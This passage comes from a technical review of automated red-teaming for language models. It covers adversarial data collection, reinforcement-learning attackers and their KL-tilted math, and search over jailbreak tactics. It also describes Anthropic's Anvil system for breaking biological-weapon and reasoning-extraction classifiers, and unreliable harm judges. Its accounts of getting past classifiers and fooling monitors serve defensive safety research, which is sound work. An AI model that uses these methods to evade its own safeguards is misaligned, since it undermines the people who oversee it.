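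A later stage of reinforcement learning selected prompts by a similar rule. The developers dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably and trained on the rest, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the teachers then reversed more than half of the rise in refusals and nearly all of the drop in compliance. The finished model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones. The developers did not train a version without the rounds, so the rounds' contribution cannot be determined from these figures.

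### Two controlled comparisons with ordinary data

A team with the budget for 10,000 new training examples could ask people to write them against a model or without one. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in a randomised experiment.

The researchers studied a task in which a model answers a question by picking out words from a short Wikipedia passage. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that BERT, a small language model, would get wrong. Another did the same with a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without trying to fool a model. All three groups used the same passages and received the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

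The researchers then built matched training sets. If two of the five questions on a passage had fooled BERT, one set received those two, another received two random questions from the same group, and a third received two from the group with no model. Each set had about 11,300 questions on the same passages. The random set separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes.

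The table shows how RoBERTa, another model of the time, scored on six of the tests after training on each set. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
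| DROP (adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests but usually hurt elsewhere. Training BERT on ordinary questions gave significantly better results than training it on adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, by more than 10 points on 6 of them.

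Training on random questions from the adversarial group also usually worked better than training on only the questions that had fooled the model, so throwing away the failed attempts made the data worse. A likely cause, Kaushik and colleagues found, is that BERT seems to have been good at dates, and workers who noticed this stopped asking about them. Questions beginning with "when" appeared 148 times in a held-out sample of ordinary questions, 103 times in the random adversarial sample and 50 times among those that fooled BERT. A model trained only on the last set gets little practice with dates. Adding the 23,100 questions from the original training set closed the gap on some but not all datasets.

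That experiment had a single round. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran twenty in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement follows from it. To make twenty rounds practical, they used only ten paragraphs, and each round took about a day.

Again there were three groups of crowdworkers. One wrote statements with no model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 statements, and other workers checked the labels. The researchers and five outside specialists wrote a test of about 1,000 statements on the same paragraphs, without a model to attack. They meant the test to be hard but not adversarial.

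For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. Its advantage then faded, and by round 20 training on data from the updated loop led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data. Data collected against the unchanging model came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. The updated loop did best despite having the fewest usable examples, 6,911 against 7,684 for ordinary collection. Its statements were also more varied in wording and grammar.

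The middle group, which attacked a fixed model, is the most informative for comparing static and adaptive data. Attacking a fixed model was better than attacking none, and attacking an updated one was better still. Workers fooled the fixed model at about the same rate throughout, so they could keep using whatever worked. The updated model became harder and harder to fool, so workers had to try something else.

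### Why the two results differ

Wallace and colleagues, who designed their study partly in response to Kaushik and colleagues, attribute the different results to the number of rounds. One round collects inputs that the current model fails on, which may be a narrow set. Over many rounds, the model's weaknesses change, so the collection becomes more varied. Their early results fit this explanation, because if they had stopped after a few rounds, they too would have concluded that ordinary data was better.

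Another difference between the experiments is that the twenty rounds produced nearly 700 checked statements per paragraph, while the question-answering sets had about three questions per passage. Ordinary writers probably run out of ideas sooner when writing hundreds of statements about the same paragraph, which would favour the adversarial groups.

The tests also differed, because the expert-written statements were about the same ten paragraphs as the training data, while the outside question-answering datasets covered new subjects and sources. Wallace and colleagues therefore showed that the loop covers a small area thoroughly, but not that it helps a model outside that area.

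Finally, Wallace and colleagues kept statements that failed to fool the model, and they started from a model already trained on three large inference datasets. The models in the main question-answering comparison learned the task only from the new questions, so they had no other training data for the task to make up for gaps in those questions.

### What carries over to safety

Safety developers should care more about adversarial tests than designers of question-answering systems do, because some of their users are trying to break the model. For safety developers, the result from Kaushik and colleagues therefore partly supports collecting failures in rounds. But a chatbot also has to handle plainly worded harmful requests and harmless questions, which correspond to the ordinary tests on which models trained on adversarial data did worse. The 2019 offensive-message classifier showed the same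 trade-off on a safety task.

Each round should keep the ordinary data and some of the failed attacks. If only successful attacks are saved, the dataset gradually fills with inputs that the last version handled badly. Beam's developers guarded against this by mixing direct requests and harmless lookalikes with the jailbreaks. Failed attacks also take little work to include, since the model has already answered them safely.

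Other parts of the comparison apply less well. People wrote all the examples in both experiments, so neither tests whether attacks written by a language model would grow more varied in the same way. An automated attacker can find one trick that works and keep repeating it. The models were also small, and their short answers were clearly right or wrong, whereas a safe reply to a harmful request can take many forms.

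A safety version of the inference experiment by Wallace and colleagues would train three copies of a chatbot on equal numbers of prompts. Each copy would get prompts from a different attacker: one with no target, one with a fixed target and one with an updated target. Diao and colleagues came close, but they did not train a target for three rounds on prompts from the original, unchanged attacker. They also stopped after three rounds. In the inference experiment, ordinary data still gave better results after three rounds, although those rounds were much smaller, at 550 statements each.

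## Sampling harmful prompts from a language model

The automated attackers described so far started from seeds in existing datasets. A language model can also write attacks from a one-line instruction, without a seed, and its developers can then train it to write more of the ones that work. Perez, Huang and colleagues tried this on a chatbot at DeepMind in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before other people do.) They never retrained the chatbot, so their results are about discovery, not transfer.

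The chatbot was Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model given a hand-written prompt to act as a conversation partner. The attacker was also Gopher, with a different prompt, so its first attacks were on-policy prompts. The attacks it wrote after training were only target-adaptive.

### Four ways to write the attacks

The researchers looked for offensive replies, such as insults and discriminatory jokes. To detect them, they trained a smaller version of Gopher on the crowdworker conversations that Xu and colleagues had collected.

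The simplest method is zero-shot sampling, in which the attacker gets an instruction but no examples. Here the instruction was the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The researchers sampled continuations until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

Few-shot sampling adds examples to the instruction. Before each new question, the researchers put five earlier questions at the top of the list, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. A question's chance of selection was proportional to exp(r/0.1), where r is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 1 was about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the zero-shot ones and were about as varied.

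For supervised training, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, instead of putting those questions in its prompt. They trained on each question only once to preserve variety. The fine-tuned attacker was about as effective as few-shot sampling, but its questions were less varied.

In reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a question, the chatbot replies, and the attacker's reward rises with the judge's score. Perez and colleagues started from the supervised attacker and added a penalty for drifting away from it. With the weakest of the three penalties they tried, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeatedly asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew an offensive reply.

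The researchers measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how many word sequences a question shares with other questions from the same method. They also scored 2,598 opening questions written by the paid crowdworkers. With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning produced questions about as effective and as varied as the crowdworkers'. Zero-shot sampling gave more variety but fewer failures, while weaker penalties gave less variety but more failures.

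### How many samples a rare failure takes

Gopher failed on about one zero-shot question in 27, which makes it an easy target. A model with safety training might fail on one prompt in 10,000 from the same kind of attacker. If q is the share of prompts that cause a failure, the chance that n independent prompts include at least one follows the same formula as repeated tries of a single prompt:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

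If each prompt has a probability q = 0.0001 of causing a failure, a test of 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of finding at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer needs about 30,000 prompts. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/q prompts, so a failure ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

If n sampled prompts produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 2,000 prompts without a failure, that limit is 0.15%. A true rate of 0.01% would be one-fifteenth of the limit, but it would still mean about 100 failures a day if users sent a million such prompts daily.

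In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) also criticize static evaluations for using far fewer prompts than a widely used model receives. This is a problem with their size rather than with using fixed prompts, since a fixed set of a million prompts would catch many rare failures.

A model-written test that finds few or no failures is also limited evidence of safety. Perez and colleagues sampled 100,000 questions asking for a home address, and only one reply contained anything like an address, which was apparently made up. They concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out valid addresses. By the 3/n rule, the rate of real addresses was probably below 3 in 100,000 for questions distributed like the attacker's. That estimate doesn't cover users who ask in ways the attacker seldom would.

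Developers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without seeing any failures. Each prompt has its own probability of producing a given harmful output. For a fixed piece of harmful text, a developer can calculate that probability from the probabilities of its tokens, even if it is only one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how the highest probability in a set of prompts grows as the set gets larger, and extends that trend to larger sets.

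In a simplified example, a developer measures 100 prompts and finds that one in ten has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of eliciting the harmful text, and one in a hundred has at least 10⁻⁴. The method transforms each probability p into −log(−log p) and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each value. Because the fit is a straight line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the size of the exponent by the same factor. Here it shrinks by a third each time, from 6 to 4 and then to about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore elicit the harmful text about 6.5% of the time, even though the developer's 100 prompts would almost certainly have elicited only safe answers.

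Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts can hold for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they measured. The forecasts assume that the trend continues and that later prompts come from the same source as the measured ones. They also give only a rate, so a developer can use them to justify a search but still has to run it to find the prompts.

### Tilting the attacker towards failures

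Reinforcement learning reduces the number of samples by changing what the attacker writes. Let p(x) be the probability that the original attacker writes prompt x, and r(x) the reward for it. Training looks for a new distribution q that earns a high average reward without moving too far from p:

maximise Σ q(x) r(x) − β Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far q has moved from p. The number β sets the price of moving. The best possible q turns out to be the original distribution "tilted" towards reward:

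q*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all prompts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for log p(x) and put the result into the objective. The reward terms cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so the objective is highest there.

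Now give every prompt that causes a failure a reward of 1 and every other prompt a reward of 0. Tilting multiplies the weight of each failing prompt by exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,026. If failing prompts started with a share of 0.0001, their new share is

(0.0001 × 22,026) / (0.9999 + 0.0001 × 22,026) ≈ 0.69

The attacker would need about 10,000 prompts per failure before tilting and between one and two afterwards. The table gives the share for other values of β.

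| β | Multiplier for failing prompts | Failing share, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | More than 99.99% |

The attacker's success rate changes abruptly between penalties of 0.2 and 0.1, so a small adjustment can turn an attacker that rarely succeeds into one that usually does.

Few-shot sampling used the same formula to choose example questions. Perez and colleagues picked examples from their half-million questions in proportion to exp(r/0.1), which amounts to sampling from a tilted version of that set, with T in the role of β. The tilt applied only to the examples. The questions the attacker then wrote resembled them but were not distributed according to the formula.

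In the paper's reinforcement learning experiments, the tilt is very sensitive to the weight of the penalty. The penalty had weight α and the reward 1 − α, so β is α/(1 − α) if the training loss matches the objective above. The reward was −log(1 − r), which grows without limit as the judge's score r approaches 1. For a question with r = 0.99, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the multiplier from 1,000 to about 46,000. That may be why the questions stayed varied under the strongest penalty, while under the weakest most of them were about one subject.

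### Prompts the attacker will not write

The tilted distribution multiplies p(x), so a prompt that the original attacker could never write still has zero probability, whatever its reward. Common sampling settings give some prompts zero probability. Perez and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which makes text more fluent by choosing each token from only the most likely ones, enough of them to make up 95% of the probability. A question of 20 tokens has 20 chances to contain an excluded token, so this setting could exclude up to 64% of the questions that the model would otherwise have written (1 − 0.95²⁰).

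A harmful prompt with a very small probability is nearly as hard to find as one with zero probability. Suppose a request for the forged doctor's note still works in a language that the safety data barely covers, and an attacker with English instructions writes such a request once in a trillion prompts. After tilting with β = 0.1, as in the example above, the request would still appear only about once in 145 million prompts.

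A smaller β would raise that figure in theory, but reinforcement learning can only reward prompts that the attacker has already written. If the attacker never writes a request in the neglected language, the reward for doing so has no effect. Even if one in 10,000 of its prompts triggers a particular failure, the attacker needs 10,000 prompts on average to get its first reward for that failure. Starting from an attacker already trained on successful prompts, as Perez and colleagues did, shortens that wait, but only for failures similar to the ones those prompts caused.

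By default, a language model tends to generate phrasings to which it assigns high probability, which are those most like its training data. These are also the phrasings most likely to have occurred to whoever wrote the static dataset, which is a problem for the claim that on-policy sampling finds rare inputs.

Perez and colleagues did, however, find things that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that most often signaled offensiveness, 37 did not occur in the crowdworker dataset. Of the 100 phrases in the attacker's questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 did not occur in anything the crowdworkers had written. Some of this difference comes from scale, because half a million questions will contain phrases that a few thousand conversations don't. A new phrase also doesn't necessarily reveal a new kind of failure.

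The two sets of questions also differed in tone. The crowdworkers were paid to provoke the chatbot, and 36% of their opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. The attacker model generated ordinary questions, such as what the chatbot found most embarrassing or what it would do on a day without rules, and some of these also drew offensive replies. An input can therefore be missing from a dataset because it looked too harmless to include, and a language model will generate many such inputs. Sampling is much less suited to finding requests phrased in ways that almost nobody, including the model, would use.

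Changing the instruction can make the attacker more likely to ask about new subjects, and it takes less work than training. When Perez and colleagues replaced the general heading with one about asking for a person's phone number, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number, and some of the numbers were real. The chatbot gave one hospital's number as its own. A heading for a new kind of failure typically took a few minutes to write. But people still have to choose the subjects, so this method can miss those they don't think of, much as a static dataset does.

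### Keeping a trained attacker from repeating itself

In the tilted distribution, two prompts with equal rewards keep the relative probability they had under the original attacker, since both get the same multiplier. The formula therefore doesn't by itself lead to repetition. If questions about invisibility were 1% of the original attacker's successes, and all successes earned the same reward, they would still be 1% of successes after ideal training.

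Real training differs from this in two ways. First, the rewards are rarely equal, and tilting exaggerates the differences. With β = 0.1, a prompt that scores 0.9 gains 2.7 times as much weight as one that scores 0.8. Second, the attacker learns from its own samples. Once it has found that invisibility works, it writes more such questions, earns more reward from them, and has fewer chances to discover anything else. Apart from the penalty, it earns the same reward whether it always succeeds with one question or a thousand.

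One way to keep an attacker model from repeating itself is to reward novelty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) add a reward for prompts that differ from the attacker's earlier ones in wording and meaning, and another for keeping its choice of words unpredictable. They found that this widened the range of attacks without making them less effective. However, the attacker can also earn the novelty reward by changing superficial details of the same trick, so the reward works only as well as its measure of difference.

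*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead trains the attacker to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. The attacker is a generative flow network, which is trained to match a given distribution rather than to maximize average reward. If four attacks are equally harmful and equally natural, each should make up a quarter of the output. An attacker that used only one of them would earn the same average reward but fail this objective. The target distribution favors prompts that are both harmful and naturally worded, much like the tilted distribution above, so the method differs more in how it trains the attacker than in its target. Lee and colleagues then fine-tune the attacker on the successful prompts it collected during this first stage.

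A third approach, from OpenAI, separates choosing attack goals from finding ways to achieve them. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) first have a language model generate a long list of attack goals, each with its own test of success. They then train an attacker to achieve each goal and reward it for using a different style from its earlier attempts. Repeating a single trick no longer earns much reward, because one that produces an insult will fail a goal about medical advice. The range of subjects is again limited, this time by what the model that wrote the list is likely to generate.

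Goals can also come from a static dataset. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One argue that attackers that invent their own strategies find only a narrow range of successes or a few dozen new tactics. The researchers took about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics from the WildJailbreak project. Each instruction to the attacker combines one request with one or more tactics. Using two tactics per request gives over 8 trillion possible instructions, far too many to try.

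*WildTeaming at Scale* had combined requests and tactics at random. Zymet and colleagues train a small network to choose the combinations, and leave the attacker's own weights alone. Each trial has five steps:

1. The program draws 500 random combinations and converts each to a short list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each combination, the network estimates an average reward and how uncertain that estimate is. The program draws a score at random from a bell curve with that average and spread.
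3. The combination with the highest score goes to the attacker, which writes a prompt from it.
4. The target answers, and a judge labels the exchange.
5. The network updates its estimates. If the attack worked, the program blocks that combination from being used again.

Thompson sampling draws scores at random, so an uncertain combination sometimes scores higher than one with a better average, and the search keeps exploring. Because the network works with meanings, a success with one request also raises its estimates for similar requests. The network can have as few as 2,201 weights, compared with billions in a language model, so it learns quickly from each result.

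Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models, using a cautious setting that explores more and an aggressive one that relies more on what has already worked. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Target | Random combination | Cautious search | Aggressive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

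The aggressive search helped most against the hardest target, where it produced 4,500 successful attacks, compared with 876 for random combination. Zymet and colleagues also report that it did better on their measures of variety. Both methods used the same attacker, instruction template, and stock of requests and tactics, so adapting the choice of instruction to the target was enough to multiply the failures found.

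It also falls between static and adaptive data, because every harm and tactic in these attacks was already in a public dataset and only the combinations and final wording were new. This helps developers who want to know which known weaknesses a particular model has, since the search covers documented harms and tactics systematically. As with *MTSA*, though, the search won't find harms missing from its starting data.

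Rahn and colleagues look for ordinary questions that make a model break its developer's rules for its character, such as not being racist or sexist, without any attempt at a jailbreak. They search over categories of questions instead of single prompts. A category is a short description, for example that the query is in Chinese and asks about family roles. One model proposes categories, and a second, trained on public records of real conversations, writes varied queries that fit each one. Each category's score combines a reward model's scores for the target model's answers with a filter's penalty for queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

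In one version of the method, reinforcement learning trains only the model that proposes categories. The query writer gets no reward, so training doesn't push it toward repeating one successful question, and the queries stay natural and varied. A second version alternates between asking a strong model what the worst queries so far have in common and trying new queries from related categories. Across seven models and 12 rules, both versions found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. The second version usually found them faster, especially with few queries.

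The failures often came from a combination of individually harmless features. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to draw the claim that AI will rule humanity if it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A static dataset might well include questions in Chinese, questions about technology and requests for lists, but not all three together. Just 20 languages, 100 topics and 10 formats make 20,000 combinations, so a test set of 2,000 prompts can cover at most a tenth of them.

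Categories also make rare failures easier to handle. If one query in 100,000 falls into a category and half of those queries cause a failure, random sampling takes 200,000 queries on average to produce one failure, and the developer might dismiss it as an accident. Once a search finds the category, a few more queries are enough to show that the failure is repeatable. The developer can then write training data for the whole category.

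### Anthropic's Anvil against human testers

By 2026, automated attackers could compete with skilled people on heavily defended systems. Anthropic runs a bounty programme that pays outside testers to find ways around its classifiers, which are separate models that block requests and answers about biological weapons. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as the programme's hundreds of participants combined.

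Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal in October. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties that ran from April to September, using the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission on 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic set the test and judged the results itself, but the best human submission for each pair is a demanding standard.

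The system is called Anvil, according to 智东西 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*. It runs many sessions of Claude, Anthropic's model, in parallel. In each one, Claude sends requests to the target, reads the replies and revises its approach, and researchers can suggest strategies to start with. Repeated attempts widen the range of prompts an attacker can produce. A prompt that Claude would almost never write from a bare instruction can become likely after fifty failed attempts, because those attempts and the target's replies are now part of the input.

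Anvil outperformed human testers more in severity and speed than in the range of strategies it found. Anthropic sampled attacks from both and had Claude sort them into 54 groups by strategy. Both had found 30 of the groups, only the human testers had found 18, and only Anvil had found 6. Anvil missed more than a third of the 48 strategies that people used. The strategies it missed were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38, compared with 0.65 for those that only Anvil found. Anvil's attacks also scored higher on average in 21 of the 30 shared groups. A developer looking for the single worst jailbreak would choose Anvil, but one collecting training examples would also want the human attacks, since a strategy that is weak against one classifier may work better against the next.

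Anvil also depends on an attacking model whose own safeguards don't block it. When Anthropic switched those safeguards on, they blocked up to 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Any plan to have a well-defended model attack itself faces a similar problem, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse to write them.

In other tests, Anthropic used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. These tests concerned confidentiality rather than harmful answers, but they directly compared fixed and adaptive attacks. 智东西 reports that when Anthropic replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got past the classifiers fell from 31.5% to 0.4% over successive versions. When Anvil could adapt, it still got through, but the number of requests it needed for half of its sessions to succeed rose from 2,631 to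 9,003 on Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Fable 5.1. The replayed attacks alone would have suggested that the newer classifiers had almost stopped extraction, although Anvil could still succeed with about three times as many requests.

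## Checking that a found prompt is harmful and new

An automated search produces a list of prompts that its judge has flagged. These prompts count as discoveries only if the answers to them really are harmful and the static dataset contains nothing similar. Checking for harm gets harder as the model gets safer, and checking for novelty depends on how the researchers measure similarity.

### Rare failures and false alarms

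Suppose a model fails on one prompt in 10,000. Its judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of all other prompts. In a million prompts, that gives:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All prompts | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged prompts, or 0.9%, are real failures. The judge labels 99% of all prompts correctly, but the other prompts outnumber the failures so heavily that its few mistakes on them swamp the failures it catches. In general, let q be the share of prompts that cause a failure, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of other prompts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right, called the judge's precision, is then

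qs / [qs + (1 − q)f]

Precision depends on how often the model fails as well as on the judge, so a judge that works well on a chatbot without safety training can be nearly useless on a well-trained one. If 3.7% of prompts caused real failures, the rate Perez and colleagues reported for Gopher, 78% of this judge's flags would be right. If only one prompt in 10,000 caused a failure, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one harmless prompt in 11,000 for most of its flags to be right.

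Real judges can have larger errors than this imaginary one. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of its flags were right. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers, though 81% to 94% of their flags were right.

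Those precision figures would not hold in a search for rare failures. If half of the 596 answers were harmful, the classifier wrongly flagged about 19% of the harmless ones. At that error rate, if one answer in 10,000 were harmful, only about one in 2,000 flagged answers would be harmful. The actual precision is probably higher, because most harmless answers in a large search are plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

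### What an attacker learns from false alarms

Now suppose the attacker's reward is 1 for every prompt the judge flags and 0 for the rest. The tilting formula multiplies the weight of every flagged prompt by the same amount, so real failures remain 0.9% of flagged prompts. With β = 0.1, flagged prompts go from 1% of the attacker's output to 99.6%, so the attacker mostly learns to produce prompts that the judge flags by mistake.

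The search finds real failures more often, in about one in 113 prompts instead of one in 10,000. But a developer who trusted the judge would report an attack success rate of 99.6%. Training the model to refuse every flagged prompt would mostly teach it to refuse harmless ones.

Actual training can give worse results than the formula predicts, because a judge's mistakes often follow a pattern. For example, if the judge flags any answer that discusses forgery in detail, the attacker will probably learn to elicit such answers long before it learns to find a few scattered real failures. Scaling the reward by the judge's confidence helps only if real failures get higher scores than false alarms.

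*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether they do. The researchers attacked four open models and collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of these answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also says that ratings thin out from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end, which fits the counts.)

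Other judges' scores showed no consistent relation to the human ratings on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One attack used a judge's score as its reward. On answers to that attack, the judge JailJudge ranked a harmful answer above a harmless one only 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On answers to a similar attack without judge feedback, it did so 64% of the time.

Repeated tries also produce false alarms, even if nobody trains the attacker. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 100. Best-of-N attacks are especially prone to this because they send up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, best-of-N had the highest success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several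 flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms but leaves out the failures that the judge missed. To estimate the true rate, a developer also has to divide by the share that the judge catches:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / share caught

In the example, 1.0089% × 0.892% / 0.9 gives back the original 0.01%.

### Second judges, human review and harmless twins

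The easiest remedy is to have a second judge check the flagged answers. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it keeps 81 of the 90 real failures and only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, and a third independent judge would raise it to 99%. But if the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 false alarms remain and precision rises to only 1.6%.

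The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that judges share mistakes. Four other judges were right only slightly more often than chance on a selection of answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. The selection is too harsh as a general test of judges, because it left out the obvious refusals that StrongREJECT had not flagged. But it is a fair test of a second judge that only has to sort the answers the first one flagged.

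It may help to ask the judge a narrower question than whether an answer is harmful in general. Beutel and colleagues, for example, give each attack goal its own test of success. For attacks on agents, which are models that act through tools, a judge may not be needed. In the AgentDojo benchmark, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending someone a phishing link.

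Human review is slower but can measure precision directly. In the example, a random sample of 500 flagged prompts would contain only four or five real failures, which would show that nearly all the flags are wrong. But reviewers who see only flagged prompts can't find the 10 failures the judge missed, which are among almost a million passed prompts.

Reviewers also need a definition of harm. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. By that rule, an unconvincing forged doctor's note still counts as harmful. A developer who counts only answers that would help a real forger will confirm fewer harmful prompts.

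In *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, Blandfort and Graham (2025) show how a judge's errors can be mistaken for discoveries. They attacked a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, which was used to detect high-stakes conversations. An attacking model wrote conversations to fool the probe, and a version of GPT-5 judged which ones were truly high-stakes. An attack counted as successful whenever the probe and the judge disagreed, so either could have been wrong.

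One attacker found that the probe raised false alarms about cheating in hobby clubs, such as a wargamer secretly modifying a model unit. Blandfort and Graham note the judge may have been wrong here, since the situation was stressful for the user. They also disagreed with some of the judge's other labels, including one that treated a mailing-address problem with an investment account as high-stakes.

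They checked novelty by comparing the patterns with those the probe's developers had already published. One pattern, serious matters buried in everyday chat, closely matched a known weakness. Three were new, but one of those was the pattern about hobby clubs, whose harm label is disputed.

The third remedy is to pair each found prompt with a harmless twin that differs only in the harmful element. If the found prompt is a request for a forged doctor's note, the twin might be a request for a film prop with an invented clinic and "PROP" printed across the page. If the judge flags the answers to both, it is probably reacting to the subject or the style, and a person should review the original prompt.

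Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, built such twins for a monitor that reads an agent's actions one at a time and decides whether to allow each one. They created 512 unsafe trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent's work) and gave each a harmless twin that is identical until the violation, where one thing changes, such as a permission or the recipient of a message. A monitor can tell the two apart only by judging that step. But GPT-5.6 both wrote and reviewed the trajectories, so the review may have missed errors that the model makes in both roles.

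### Four ways to measure novelty

Checking whether an attacker's prompts are new requires comparing them with the static dataset. Measures of variety, such as the one in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), compare the prompts only with one another, so an attacker that copied a varied static dataset word for word would score well without finding any new prompts.

**Word overlap** is the share of a found prompt's words, or short word sequences, that also occur in a static prompt. Self-BLEU measures overlap within a single set of prompts, but it can be adapted to measure novelty by comparing found prompts with the static dataset instead. Word overlap takes little compute and is easy to interpret, but it misses similarities between prompts that use synonyms. For example, "Draft a bogus physician's letter to show an employer" shares only the word "a" with "Write a fake doctor's note for my boss".

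**Distance to the nearest static prompt** handles synonyms better. An encoder turns each prompt x into a vector φ(x), and novelty is the distance to the closest prompt s in the static set S:

d(x, S) = minimum over s in S of [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(s))]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *PersonaTeaming* (2025), which uses personas to vary its attacks, measures the distance from each successful prompt to its seed and to the nearest other prompt.

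The distance between two prompts' embeddings depends on the encoder, and it can reflect the prompts' topics more than how they disguise their requests. According to *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), variety in embeddings does not necessarily mean variety in attack styles or kinds of harm. Changing case or adding irrelevant opening text can also increase the distance without changing the attack.

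**Coverage of a list of tactics** ignores such edits. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a list of 34 techniques for building prompt injections and counts a technique as covered once an attack that uses it succeeds. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled each attack three times without being told which attacker wrote it, and only labels that at least two runs agreed on were kept.

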